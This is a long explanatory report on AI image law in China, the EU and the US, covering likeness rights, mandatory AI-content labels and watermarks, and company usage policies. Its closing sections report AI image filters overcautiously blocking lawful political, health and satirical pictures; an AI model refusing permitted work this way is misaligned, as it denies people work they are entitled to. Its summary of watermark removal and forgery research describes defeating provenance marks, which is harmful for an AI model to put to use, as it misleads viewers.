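A picture of a real person can be unlawful even if it is neither sexual nor political. One example is a picture of an actor holding a soft drink he never endorsed. A company has to ask whether people can recognise the person and whether that person consented. Without consent, it matters whether the picture is used to sell something, whether it is parody or news, and whether the person is dead. Chinese law puts most weight on consent. In the EU, data protection law applies alongside national rights in one's own image. American law focuses mostly on whether someone is using the person for profit.

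### Whether people recognise the person

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects any image by which people can identify someone. *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责* (2026), an article in China's *Legal Daily* (法治日报), describes how the Beijing Internet Court applied this test in March 2026. The actress Dilraba had sued two companies over a short drama with an AI-made character who looked like her. The companies replied that the likeness was a coincidence and that nobody had entered a prompt pointing to her. The court rejected this defence, partly because many viewers had named her in their comments. A company therefore can't rely on a filter that only blocks celebrities' names.

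The same court reached a different result in 2024, when a woman who posts videos in traditional dress sued a face-swap app. The app had turned her videos into templates and replaced her face with users' faces. The remaining clothes, make-up and lighting did not identify her, so the court found no violation of her likeness right. It still ruled against the app because the swap had processed her facial data without consent.

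It is harder to decide whether a blended face shows a real person. 北京日报's *AI短剧何以“一张脸演百剧”？* (2026), a *Beijing Daily* investigation, describes a woman known as Qihai, who works as a model. She found her face on a violent villain in one AI drama and later saw advertisements with characters who shared her proportions and moles but differed in small details. She suspects that China's main AI models learned her face from the first producer's use of her pictures. Her suspicion is unproven, and using a photograph as a reference does not by itself change a model's parameters. The legal scholar 阮 (2026), in *论人工智能时代肖像可识别性的判断标准*, argues that the test for recognition should depend on whether the dispute concerns dignity, identity or money.

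The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, including a generated picture of a real person in a false scene. American courts have also allowed claims over images that do not show the person's face. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a board like the one on her show.

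### Who must consent, and to what

Article 1019 of China's Civil Code forbids violating someone's likeness right by defacing their image or forging it "by technical means". It also forbids making, using or publishing a person's likeness without consent, unless another law allows it. The ban on making a likeness could cover a picture that the user never shares. Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a service that edits faces or voices must prompt the user to tell the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. The provisions don't require the service to check that the user did so.

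China's Supreme People's Court gave judges national guidance in September 2026. Under 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), a person can sue if someone generates a recognisable digital figure of them without consent and then uses or publishes it. A user is liable for deliberately inducing a generator to make harmful content. The provider is liable if it receives notice and does not promptly take steps such as blocking the prompts. The notice must include initial evidence and the complainant's real identity.

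Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance creates no new law and makes fault the usual basis for liability. A court official told 刘 (2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*) that a victim who can't wait for a judgment may ask for an injunction against the user or the service. Dilraba's case shows that a company that publishes a finished work may have to check it earlier. The court held the broadcaster liable for failing to review the likeness, even though it had licensed the drama.

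The Cyberspace Administration of China also wants specific rules for "digital humans". According to 黄 in the lawyers' guide *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, its draft of 3 April 2026 defines them as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and have features such as a voice, behaviour, interactive ability or personality. This clearly covers an AI presenter but probably not a single still portrait. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* reports that the draft requires separate consent before data processing, and Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* adds security assessments and algorithm filing. The consultation closed on 6 May, and no final version is on record. The draft is separate from the measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect on 15 July and which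 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) list separately in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*.

Under the GDPR, consent is only one possible legal basis for using a face. A company can also rely on a legitimate interest if the person's interests don't outweigh it, which is easier to argue for a news illustration than for an advertisement. The person can object or request deletion. The regulation exempts purely personal activity, such as making a private birthday card, but the exemption doesn't extend to the company running the generator. It is less clear whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in 2024 that this depends on how easily someone could extract the data. If a model can draw a recognisable minister from a name alone, its developer will struggle to argue that the model is anonymous.

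A safeguard that compares every uploaded face with a database of politicians may need a legal basis under the GDPR for scanning everyone else. The GDPR treats a photograph as biometric data when software processes it to identify someone uniquely, and it generally forbids such processing without explicit consent or another specific exception.

National laws add rights that do not depend on data processing. Germany's 1907 law on images requires consent to publish or display a portrait, with exceptions for current events and art. Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, made it a crime to spread AI-altered images, videos or voices of a person without their consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. The offence applies only if the content can deceive people about its authenticity and causes the person unjust harm. Prosecutors usually need a complaint from the victim, but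 not when the victim is, for example, a public authority targeted because of its functions.

Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law. Anyone, famous or not, could object when someone makes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice available to the public. The victim would not have to prove deception or financial loss. The government planned for the amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026, but it may not be in force, so a company should check the current Danish Copyright Act before relying on the amendment.

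### Commercial use and the right of publicity

China's earlier civil law forbade the use of a likeness for profit. The Civil Code dropped the profit requirement, so profit now affects damages more than liability. In the United States, commercial use is still central to most claims under the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. Most states recognise this right through statutes or court decisions. New York's statute on living people, for example, requires written consent for use in advertising or trade.

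Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, extended the state's law to protect a person's voice as well as their face. It also makes a company liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. A site that sells "any celebrity in your advert" clearly risks liability. A general image generator has a good defence because most of its output shows no particular person, but its marketing could weaken that defence.

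A separate California law covers performers' contracts. Since January 2025, a clause letting a studio replace a performer's own work with a digital replica has been unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. New York has a similar law. In China, the video platform iQiyi announced in April 2026 that more than a hundred performers had joined its AI library, but several of those named then denied having authorised AI use. According to 法治日报, iQiyi said that joining meant only a willingness to negotiate and that each use needed its own contract.

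The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas, with a notice-and-removal system for platforms and liability for products designed primarily to make them. Members of both parties reintroduced it in April 2025. Neither chamber has recorded a final vote, so state law still governs these cases.

### Parody, news and realism

Article 1020 of China's Civil Code permits some uses of a person's image without consent, including unavoidable use in news reporting, limited use in teaching or research, and use in the public interest. It doesn't mention parody. A comedian would have to rely on the public-interest exception, which is a poor fit for a joke meant only to amuse.

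The Danish proposal expressly exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of those in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. Italy's crime has no express exemption for parody, but an obvious joke can't deceive anyone about its authenticity. The GDPR leaves member states to reconcile data protection with journalism and art.

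In 2005 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a satirical photomontage in a business magazine that put the head of Deutsche Telekom's chief executive on another body. The montage was obvious, but the magazine had also subtly altered his face. The court held that viewers take a photograph as a true record of someone's appearance, so satire did not excuse a change they couldn't detect. This reasoning applies well to AI images, because generators often make slight changes to a face that the user didn't request.

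American courts use different tests to weigh the right of publicity against the First Amendment. California's test comes from *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), a case about an artist who sold T-shirts with his realistic charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. The state's Supreme Court asked whether he had transformed the likeness into something more than an imitation, and ruled that he had not. In 2003, two musicians who objected to a comic book lost under the same test because the comic had transformed them into half-worm villains. Missouri's courts instead ask whether a work's main purpose is to exploit the person's commercial value or to make an expressive comment.

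The transformation test puts photorealistic images at a disadvantage, since users often choose a generator for its accuracy. But realism doesn't always defeat a First Amendment defence. In 2018 a California appeal court protected a television drama that portrayed the actress Olivia de Havilland without her permission. The judges doubted that the right of publicity applied to such a drama, and found the work transformative in any case because her character was a small part of it. A generated portrait on its own would have a weaker defence than the same face used in a story.

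### After death

The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, although member states may do so. The periods vary widely.

| Place | Protection after death | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| China | No fixed period | A spouse, child or parent sues, or another close relative if none survives |
| Germany | 10 years for portraits | Relatives' consent; gross insults to dignity can be unlawful for longer |
| Italy | No fixed period | Consent of the spouse and children, then of other relatives |
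| Denmark, as proposed in 2025 | 50 years | A realistic digital imitation made public |
| California | 70 years | The likeness had commercial value at death or because of it |
| New York | 40 years | The person lived permanently in New York at death |
| Tennessee | 10 years, and longer while the heirs use the likeness commercially | Commercial use without authorisation |

California and New York also have rules for digital replicas of dead performers. California's rule, in force since January 2025, covers expressive audiovisual works and sound recordings. It sets minimum damages of $10,000 and has exceptions for news, satire, parody and biography. It does not cover a still picture on a poster, which falls under the older rule on advertising. New York tightened its consent requirement in December 2025.

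The September opinion from China's top court expressly covers the AI "revival" of the dead. Relatives can sue when an unauthorised digital figure harms the dead person's name, likeness or reputation. *The law of digital afterlife* (Cheng, 2025) describes China as the place where this technology and its commercial use are most advanced. In November 2026, a drama called *Dream Back to the Red Chamber* used AI composites of 17 actors from a 1987 television classic, at least one of whom has died. The platform withdrew the drama the evening accusations spread.

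### A dead actor and a living politician

A watch company might use an AI generator to make a photorealistic picture of a film actor who died fifteen years ago, then print it on posters without anyone's permission. Clearly labeling the picture as AI-made would give the company very little legal protection in China, the European Union or the United States.

If a watch company advertises with an AI-generated picture of a dead actor, the actor's close relatives can sue in China. Germany protects portraits for ten years after death, so a respectful poster of an actor who died longer ago than that is probably lawful, while Italy still requires the family's consent. In the United States, the actor's rights may depend on where the actor lived. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected the claims of Marilyn Monroe's estate because she had lived permanently in New York, which then recognised no right of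 publicity after death. If the actor lived permanently in California at death, the watch company needs a licence. The generator's provider faces less legal risk than the watch company, but it can infer the likely use from a request that names both an actor and a product.

The second picture shows a serving finance minister riding a unicycle through parliament while dropping coins. In China, the minister could sue over the unauthorised likeness, but the political content rules would probably block the picture before that. In the EU, the scene is lawful satire if viewers can see that it never happened. The Danish exemption and Germany's exception for current events would both cover it. In the United States, the First Amendment protects it. Under *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), public figures cannot recover damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact that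 meets the defamation test for public figures.

Using the scene to sell something does not necessarily change the answer. In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the car-hire company Sixt, which had put a crossed-out photograph of Oskar Lafontaine, a finance minister who had resigned, in an advertisement about employees who leave during their probation. The advertisement commented on a current event and did not suggest that he recommended Sixt. An AI picture of the minister smiling beside a hire car would suggest a recommendation. American courts would similarly distinguish comment from endorsement, but a company that sells mugs with the minister's realistic face on them could still lose under California's transformation test.

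### Does owning one's face protect it better?

Supporters of the Danish proposal and the NO FAKES Act want people to control their likeness much as authors control their work. The alternative is a rule against deception, such as the one in Italy's criminal law. The watch poster is the best argument for a property-like right. A rule against deception would not cover the poster because it deceives nobody, yet the company has taken something that actors and their heirs normally sell.

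In the United States, treating the right of publicity as property also affects whether victims can sue platforms, because Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post, has an exception for intellectual property. In 2021 the Third Circuit held that this exception includes a state right of publicity, in a case about a newsreader whose photograph had appeared in an online dating advertisement. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal intellectual property. A victim may therefore be able to sue a platform over a picture in Pennsylvania but not in California.

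Treating a person's likeness as property works less well for people whose faces have little market value. 北京日报 found recruiters offering ordinary people about 200 yuan (roughly 30 dollars) for a year's use of their faces in AI dramas, and models 800 to 1,000 yuan per drama. Some recruiters asked for a bare-faced photograph marked as authorised before showing any contract. Tennessee allows people to sell the right to their likeness entirely. China's Civil Code lets them license it but not transfer or give up the right, and requires unclear licence terms to be interpreted in their favour. The NO FAKES bill would likewise let living people license their likeness but not sell the right itself.

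The same investigation suggests why consent rules can still work at such low prices. Producers said they pay for faces because they can lose millions of yuan spent on promotion if a platform withdraws a drama after a complaint. The threat of removal therefore matters more to them than the damages an unknown person might win. Hongguo, a platform that the actress Zhao Liying is suing in a case still undecided, reported that by October 2026 it had blocked, removed or corrected 43,992 works suspected of violating likeness rights. It had stopped nearly all of them before any complaint, according to 李 (2026), in *AI短剧“盗脸”病，及早治*. The platform acted on its own suspicions, not court findings, so some producers may have lost lawful work over a chance resemblance.

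A property-like right therefore protects actors and their heirs better than a deception rule does. But for most people, the power to refuse and to have a picture removed is more useful, and China and Germany provide it without treating the face as something to sell. A deception rule is still useful against fake endorsements because it also protects buyers. Someone who bought a useless medicine from an imitation of a real doctor has grounds for complaint even if the doctor never finds out. China's internet regulator reported on 6 November that it had acted against 3,961 accounts that used AI to imitate public figures, often to sell goods.

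## Marking images as made by AI: labels, metadata and watermarks

A rule against deception can require a notice that AI made a realistic picture instead of forbidding the picture. China and the European Union require generators to mark their images, and California has required this of the largest generators since August 2026. Anyone who looks at the picture can see a visible label, and software can use a machine-readable mark to recognise the picture after someone has moved it to another site.

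### How marks work and how they get lost

A visible label is text or an icon on or beside the picture. Anyone can crop it out, or paint over it with an AI image editor.

Metadata are text fields stored in the file alongside the pixels, such as the date or the camera model. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, defines a field that records whether AI made an image. Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google use it, according to IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements*. A screenshot copies only the pixels, so it loses the original's metadata. Many websites also delete metadata when they compress an upload.

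A signed provenance record makes tampering detectable. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The generator writes statements into the file, such as which system made the picture and when. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer. If someone has retouched the picture without adding a new signed entry, the hashes no longer match. But anyone can delete the record, which leaves an unsigned file like most real photographs. The signature proves who made the statements but doesn't prove that they are true.

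A hidden watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, which a matching detector can find. Suppose the pattern encodes 100 bits (ones and zeros). In an unmarked picture, about 50 will match by chance, and 75 or more will match less than once in a million pictures, so 75 is a safe threshold. Compression and resizing corrupt some bits, but the detector will still recognize a marked picture unless fewer than 75 remain correct. A lower threshold would catch more damaged pictures but wrongly flag more real photographs.

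| Mark | Screenshot | Cropping | Compression on upload | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Survives | Often lost | Survives | Easy |
| Plain metadata | Lost | Depends on the software | Often lost | Easy |
| Signed record | Lost | No longer matches unless the editor adds an entry | Often lost | Easy to delete, hard to forge |
| Hidden watermark | Usually survives | Usually survives if enough of the picture remains | Usually survives | Needs special tools |

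Some companies combine these marks. If an image loses its provenance record, an identifier in its watermark can let software find a stored copy. With open-weight models, how easily users can remove the watermarking depends largely on where the developer put it. The original Stable Diffusion code added the watermark in a separate step, which users could delete.

### China: labels at the source and checks by platforms

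China's Labeling Measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AGORA's English text, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), sets out duties for generators, platforms, app stores and users. Every generated image must carry metadata identifying it as AI-made. A visible label is required only if the image could confuse or mislead the public. The Measures don't define confusion, but the accompanying standard lists text-to-image services among the typical cases, so a general image generator probably needs the visible label. Files that users download must contain the visible label too.

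China's mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how AI-generated images must be labelled. According to a translation in the newsletter Geopolitechs, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the label must contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with the word for "generated" or "synthesised". It must sit at an edge or corner, and the height of its lettering must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the picture's shortest side. The metadata go in a field named "AIGC", which records whether AI made the picture, the generator's name or code, a unique number for the picture, and the name and number that the latest platform added.

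The standard permits a hidden watermark but doesn't require one. Yu Yonghe, a bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration of China, says in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that this is because many small and medium-sized platforms lack the technical capacity. The metadata also record only the latest platform, to save costs, so an investigator can't trace the image's full route from the file.

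Platforms in China must check the metadata of what users upload and add a notice to AI content. Inside Privacy (2025), a law firm's blog, describes three categories of such content: confirmed (the metadata identify it as AI-generated), possible (only the user declares it) and suspected (the platform has found other traces of AI). OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes active detection as a duty, but Yu writes that the system does not make detection mandatory. The wording of the rules favours Yu's reading, because the duty to label suspected content begins only once a platform has detected traces of AI.

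App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling documents. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

Article 9 lets a user, such as an artist, ask for an image without a visible label. The provider may supply one if its user agreement explains that the duty to label passes to the user, and if it keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. The metadata must stay in the file. An artist who posts the picture online must still declare that it is AI-generated. The Measures are less clear about a printed poster, since the user's duty concerns online publication.

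### The European Union: a mark from the provider, a label from the deployer

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on generated images and to give people a way to detect it. The requirement covers cartoons as well as realistic pictures, but not standard editing or changes that leave the content substantially the same. The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 exempt red-eye removal, minor cropping and colouring a black-and-white photograph. Swapping a face requires a mark, as does removing a person if that changes what the picture means.

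Article 50(4) requires a deployer to disclose that a deepfake is AI-made with a label people can see without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The guidelines extend this duty to scenes that could plausibly exist. A label can therefore be required for a picture of an invented flood or an advertisement in which AI makes a product look better than it is, but not for a picture of an elephant driving a car.

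Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but only in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. For example, a caption might be enough if an icon on the picture would spoil the joke. This rule is much milder than California's demand for full-screen disclaimers on election satire. It would probably cover a satirical picture of a finance minister on a unicycle, but not a picture of celebrities doing something that never happened, with no satirical point.

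The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a work mixing information and creativity is treated as informative, so the full duty applies. A fake news photograph whose joke depends on briefly fooling viewers will probably need the ordinary label.

The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but it doesn't name a technique. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., June 2026) concludes that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. Companies that sign the Code therefore put both signed metadata and a hidden watermark in their images. IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for metadata.

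As far as technically feasible, the marks must survive screenshots, compression, cropping, mirroring, and printing followed by scanning, but the Code sets no threshold for how well. Signatories must also offer a free detection tool, although smaller companies may charge heavy users. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detection interoperable, so that a journalist doesn't have to try every company's tool. The Code requires the visible label to show the capital letters "AI", either as a free EU icon or in an equivalent design, but sets no minimum size.

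WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, wanted the second draft of the Code to do more about privacy, the integrity of the provenance chain and open-weight models. The final Code still makes a picture's editing history optional. It also lets developers of open-source models simply advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata.

The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the Code's part on providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs. Midjourney, xAI, ByteDance and Alibaba are not on the list, but they must still comply with Article 50, and under the guidelines they should compare their own measures with the Code's. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that signing is not a safe harbour, because authorities can still investigate what a signatory does.

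Systems launched since 2 August 2026 have had to mark their images from the start. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to begin, so all of them must now do so. The duty to label deepfakes has applied since 2 August. Images made before that date need neither a mark nor a label.

### California's law and voluntary marking

US federal law does not require generators to mark images. California's SB 942 was due to start on 1 January 2026, but AB 853, set out in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, postponed it to 2 August. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that it took effect then. The law applies to generators that people in California can access and that have more than a million monthly visitors or users.

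These companies must put a hidden disclosure in every image. It gives, directly or through a link, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. It must be permanent or extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The companies must also offer users a visible label and run a free public detection tool. If they learn that a licensee has disabled the disclosures, they must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Only public authorities can sue, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

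From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also requires large platforms to detect standard provenance data in what users post, according to CalMatters. Platforms must tell users when such data exist and may not knowingly remove them. The threshold is two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review. From the same date, sites that offer models for download may not knowingly host a generator that leaves out the hidden disclosure. That rule could affect open-weight models more than any provision of the EU Code. Camera makers must offer a similar disclosure for real photographs on devices first produced for sale from 2028.

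SB 942 applies regardless of what a picture shows, so it avoids the main weakness of the election laws that courts struck down. A company could still argue that a required disclosure is compelled speech.

Marking is mostly voluntary for smaller generators in the United States. OpenAI has attached C2PA records to its images since 2024. Google adds its own watermark, SynthID, and Gowal and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with it.

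### One image under three regimes

Suppose a generator with several million users makes a realistic picture, 1,024 pixels wide and 1,536 high, of a railway station in a flood that never happened. An insurance company wants to use it in an advertisement in Shanghai, Lyon and Los Angeles.

In China, the label on an image 1,024 pixels wide and 1,536 high must have lettering at least 52 pixels high, which is 5 per cent of the width, rounded up. A label reading "AI生成" ("AI-generated") at that height covers about half a per cent of the picture. If it sits 20 pixels above the bottom edge, it can be removed by cropping the bottom 72 rows or by cutting a square from the top of the picture for a social media post.

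| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | At least 52 pixels high, at an edge or corner | "AI" icon or equivalent, added by the insurer because the picture is a deepfake | Only if the user wants it |
| Metadata | "AIGC" field with the generator's name or code and the picture's number | Signed, time-stamped statement that AI made it, under the Code | Provider, system and version, date and time, identifier |
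| Hidden watermark | Optional | Required under the Code | Optional if another disclosure is hard enough to remove |
| Outside the file | Platforms check the metadata | Free detection tool | Free detection tool |

One image file can satisfy all three sets of rules. Its visible label should display "AI" most prominently and keep the Chinese word, because an English-only label may not meet the Chinese standard. The C2PA record can carry the four details California requires, and the watermark can repeat the identifier. The generator must write the "AIGC" field before it signs the file, because changing the file afterward would break the signature.

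An image file that satisfies all three jurisdictions' rules may stop doing so once it reaches a Chinese platform. China's Measures require the platform to write its own name and number into the metadata. Unless the platform also adds a signed C2PA entry, European software may report that someone has tampered with the picture.

The regimes also differ on personal data. Chinese metadata can include a citizen's identification number if the generator belongs to an individual (Bond and Ren, 2025, *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*). The European Commission says that marking should not involve information about a picture's creator. A company avoids the conflict by using its business code.

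### Compliance and robustness in practice

Before these duties began, most generators did not mark their images well. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38 per cent and visible deepfake labelling in 18 per cent. Platforms often ignored existing marks. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on large platforms, which correctly labelled about 30 per cent. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an OpenAI video with its C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this.

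China's regulator reports much larger numbers. Yu writes that in the first four months the main generators and chatbots labelled more than 150 billion items, including text, and provided over a billion labelled files, while platforms added notices to more than 220 million items. These figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate because they count only labelled content.

In June 2026, during a new enforcement campaign, OCPL found clearly AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and the social media platform Rednote (Xiaohongshu). An earlier campaign removed 960,000 problem items of various kinds in two months, but Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day. Some generators also charge for clean files, which the rules allow as an exception. ByteDance's Dreamina puts a visible mark on free images and sells unmarked ones to subscribers, and its overseas video service leaves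 out the mark by default. Shops on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, sell services that remove marks, despite the ban.

When the metadata are gone, platforms use classifiers that look for traces of AI. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors recognised 91 per cent of fully AI-made images, but only 55 per cent of real images that AI had partly changed. Accuracy can fall by up to 40 percentage points on images from unfamiliar models. Platforms also flag human work as AI-made, and some digital artists now livestream their drawing to prove that the work is their own.

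Hidden watermarks survive ordinary handling better than metadata does, but a determined attacker can remove them. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built a removal tool called UnMarker that works without any knowledge of the watermark. It cut the best detection rate to 43 per cent for schemes that alter a picture's overall structure, which are among the hardest to remove. The winning team in a 2024 removal contest erased 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with little visible damage. Attackers can also forge marks. Müller and colleagues (2025) copied one type of watermark from a single marked image onto unrelated real photographs. A politician could use that method to pass off a genuine photograph as AI-made.

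A missing watermark doesn't prove that a picture was made without AI, and a watermark without a valid signature is weak evidence in a dispute. Marks are still useful for the great majority of pictures, because their makers never try to remove them.

### Do labels change what viewers believe?

In the Chinese regulator's survey, 60 per cent of respondents said that labels helped them identify AI content. The survey recorded opinions and did not test whether labels kept people from being fooled. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of labels in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Every label they tried reduced belief in the claim made in an AI-generated post, but a label saying only that AI had made the content had little effect on whether people would engage with the post.

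Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by a human. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling headlines "false". A charity that illustrates a true report with a labelled AI picture may therefore lose some credibility.

The opposite worry is that people will trust whatever has no label. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this effect with fact-checkers' warnings. People were willing to share 36.2 per cent of the false headlines without a warning when other false headlines had one, compared with 29.8 per cent when no headline did.

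Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found something similar for images in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels on AI images made both false and true claims less credible. False claims illustrated with real, unlabelled photographs became more credible when other images had labels. An unlabelled AI fake would probably also become more credible, because viewers would take it for a real photograph. If platforms label only about 30 per cent of AI images, as in Indicator's test, this could happen with many fakes.

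A good reason not to present labels as protection against fraud is that a fraudster will remove them. The case for labels is stronger for advertisers, publishers and other businesses that an authority can identify and fine.

In the Pennycook experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as verified. California's rule for cameras could do something similar for pictures by giving real photographs a provenance record. But people will keep using older cameras and phones for years, so viewers who learn to distrust pictures without one will also distrust most genuine pictures.

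## What companies forbid beyond the law

OpenAI, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, the German developer of the FLUX models, forbid customers to use their generators for political campaigning, even when the law allows it. In the EU and the United States, for example, a candidate for a town council can lawfully illustrate a leaflet with a truthful AI picture that carries any notice the law requires. The laws that require these notices do not oblige a company to make the picture.

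### The written rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid campaigning, non-consensual intimate content and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled" messages, including pictures, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The page sets no threshold for "scaled", so a candidate can't tell whether one picture on 3,000 leaflets counts. OpenAI lets campaigns use its tools to draft speeches and plan events, and says the limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

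Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans sexually explicit content, hate speech and "the insulting of others", which could cover much political satire. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are stricter and ban nudity, people in showers and "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". A caricature of a chancellor might break that last rule even though it is lawful throughout the EU.

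SpaceXSI (2026), which now runs xAI's chatbot and image generator, Grok, has the most permissive rules. It has no specific rule on political images or hateful symbols. An earlier xAI policy banned pornographic likenesses, and the current one also bans undressing real people. xAI had already restricted this in January 2026 after a global backlash (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Elon Musk announced on 12 March that Grok's image tool may show whatever an R-rated film may show (Netflix Junkie, *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards*).

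Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) requires "verified, documented, and informed consent" for realistic sexual or degrading pictures of a real person. A clause for EU users repeats the wording of the new ban on nudification tools. The policy also covers modified versions of the company's models. Under its *Responsible AI Development Policy*, the company filters unlawful content on its own servers only "when law requires".

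| Company and date of policy | Political figures | Adult nudity | Real people | Hateful symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | No campaigning or election interference | No general ban | No likeness without consent if it could pass as authentic | No specific rule; hate-based violence banned |
| Google, 17 December 2024 | No deceptive claims about democratic processes | Banned if sexually explicit | No impersonation meant to deceive | Hate speech banned, with possible exceptions |
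| Midjourney, undated | No campaign images; nothing "inflammatory" | Banned | Nothing that could harass, defame or harm | Banned if people may see the image as racist or derogatory |
| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | No specific rule | No general ban | No undressing, pornography, deceptive impersonation or false light | No specific rule |
| Black Forest Labs, 4 August 2026 | No campaigning or misleading of voters | No general ban | No sexual, degrading or misleading realism without consent | No specific rule |

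ByteDance and Alibaba are hard to compare with Western companies because Article 4 and the obscenity law in mainland China already forbid much of what Western companies refuse voluntarily. Alibaba released its Qwen-Image model in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no content rules, so whoever hosts a copy decides what to refuse. In February 2026, ByteDance stopped users of its video generator, Seedance 2.0, from uploading real people's pictures as references, after a creator showed that it could imitate his voice from a photograph of his face. This went further than Chinese law, which would have allowed such uploads with consent.

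A written policy is also a poor guide to what a filter will block. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, reports results for requests designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the Sunburst model, OpenAI's safeguards blocked 89.1 per cent of the sexual requests but only 9.2 per cent of the political ones. The generator answered 90.4 per cent of the political requests with a picture that OpenAI's automated check classified as safe. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often the system refuses ordinary users. OpenAI also lists "religious satire" among the content it wants to guard against, although its Usage Policies don't mention it and American law protects it.

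Policies can also influence a model's training. The 2024 study *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* notes that many developers describe training from human feedback as a way to make their models follow those policies. Changing a policy therefore doesn't by itself change a model trained under the old one.

### From banned subjects to banned uses

In July 2022 OpenAI told users of DALL·E 2 to keep their pictures "G-rated", the American film rating for all ages. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) reproduces the full policy, which barred pictures of politicians, ballot boxes, protests, hateful symbols and public figures. Users could not upload a realistic face, even their own. The policy also barred pictures about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, so a picture for a breast cancer leaflet was against the rules, and a more accurate filter would still have had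 to block it.

When Grimm asked for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis Bacon, the service displayed a warning that further violations could lead to suspension, without identifying the rule the request had broken. Grimm argues that the bans on political and health content mainly protected OpenAI's reputation. One user's experience isn't enough to establish how often the filter made such mistakes, but the breadth of the policy supports Grimm's argument, since it covered even pictures of ballot boxes, few of which harm anyone.

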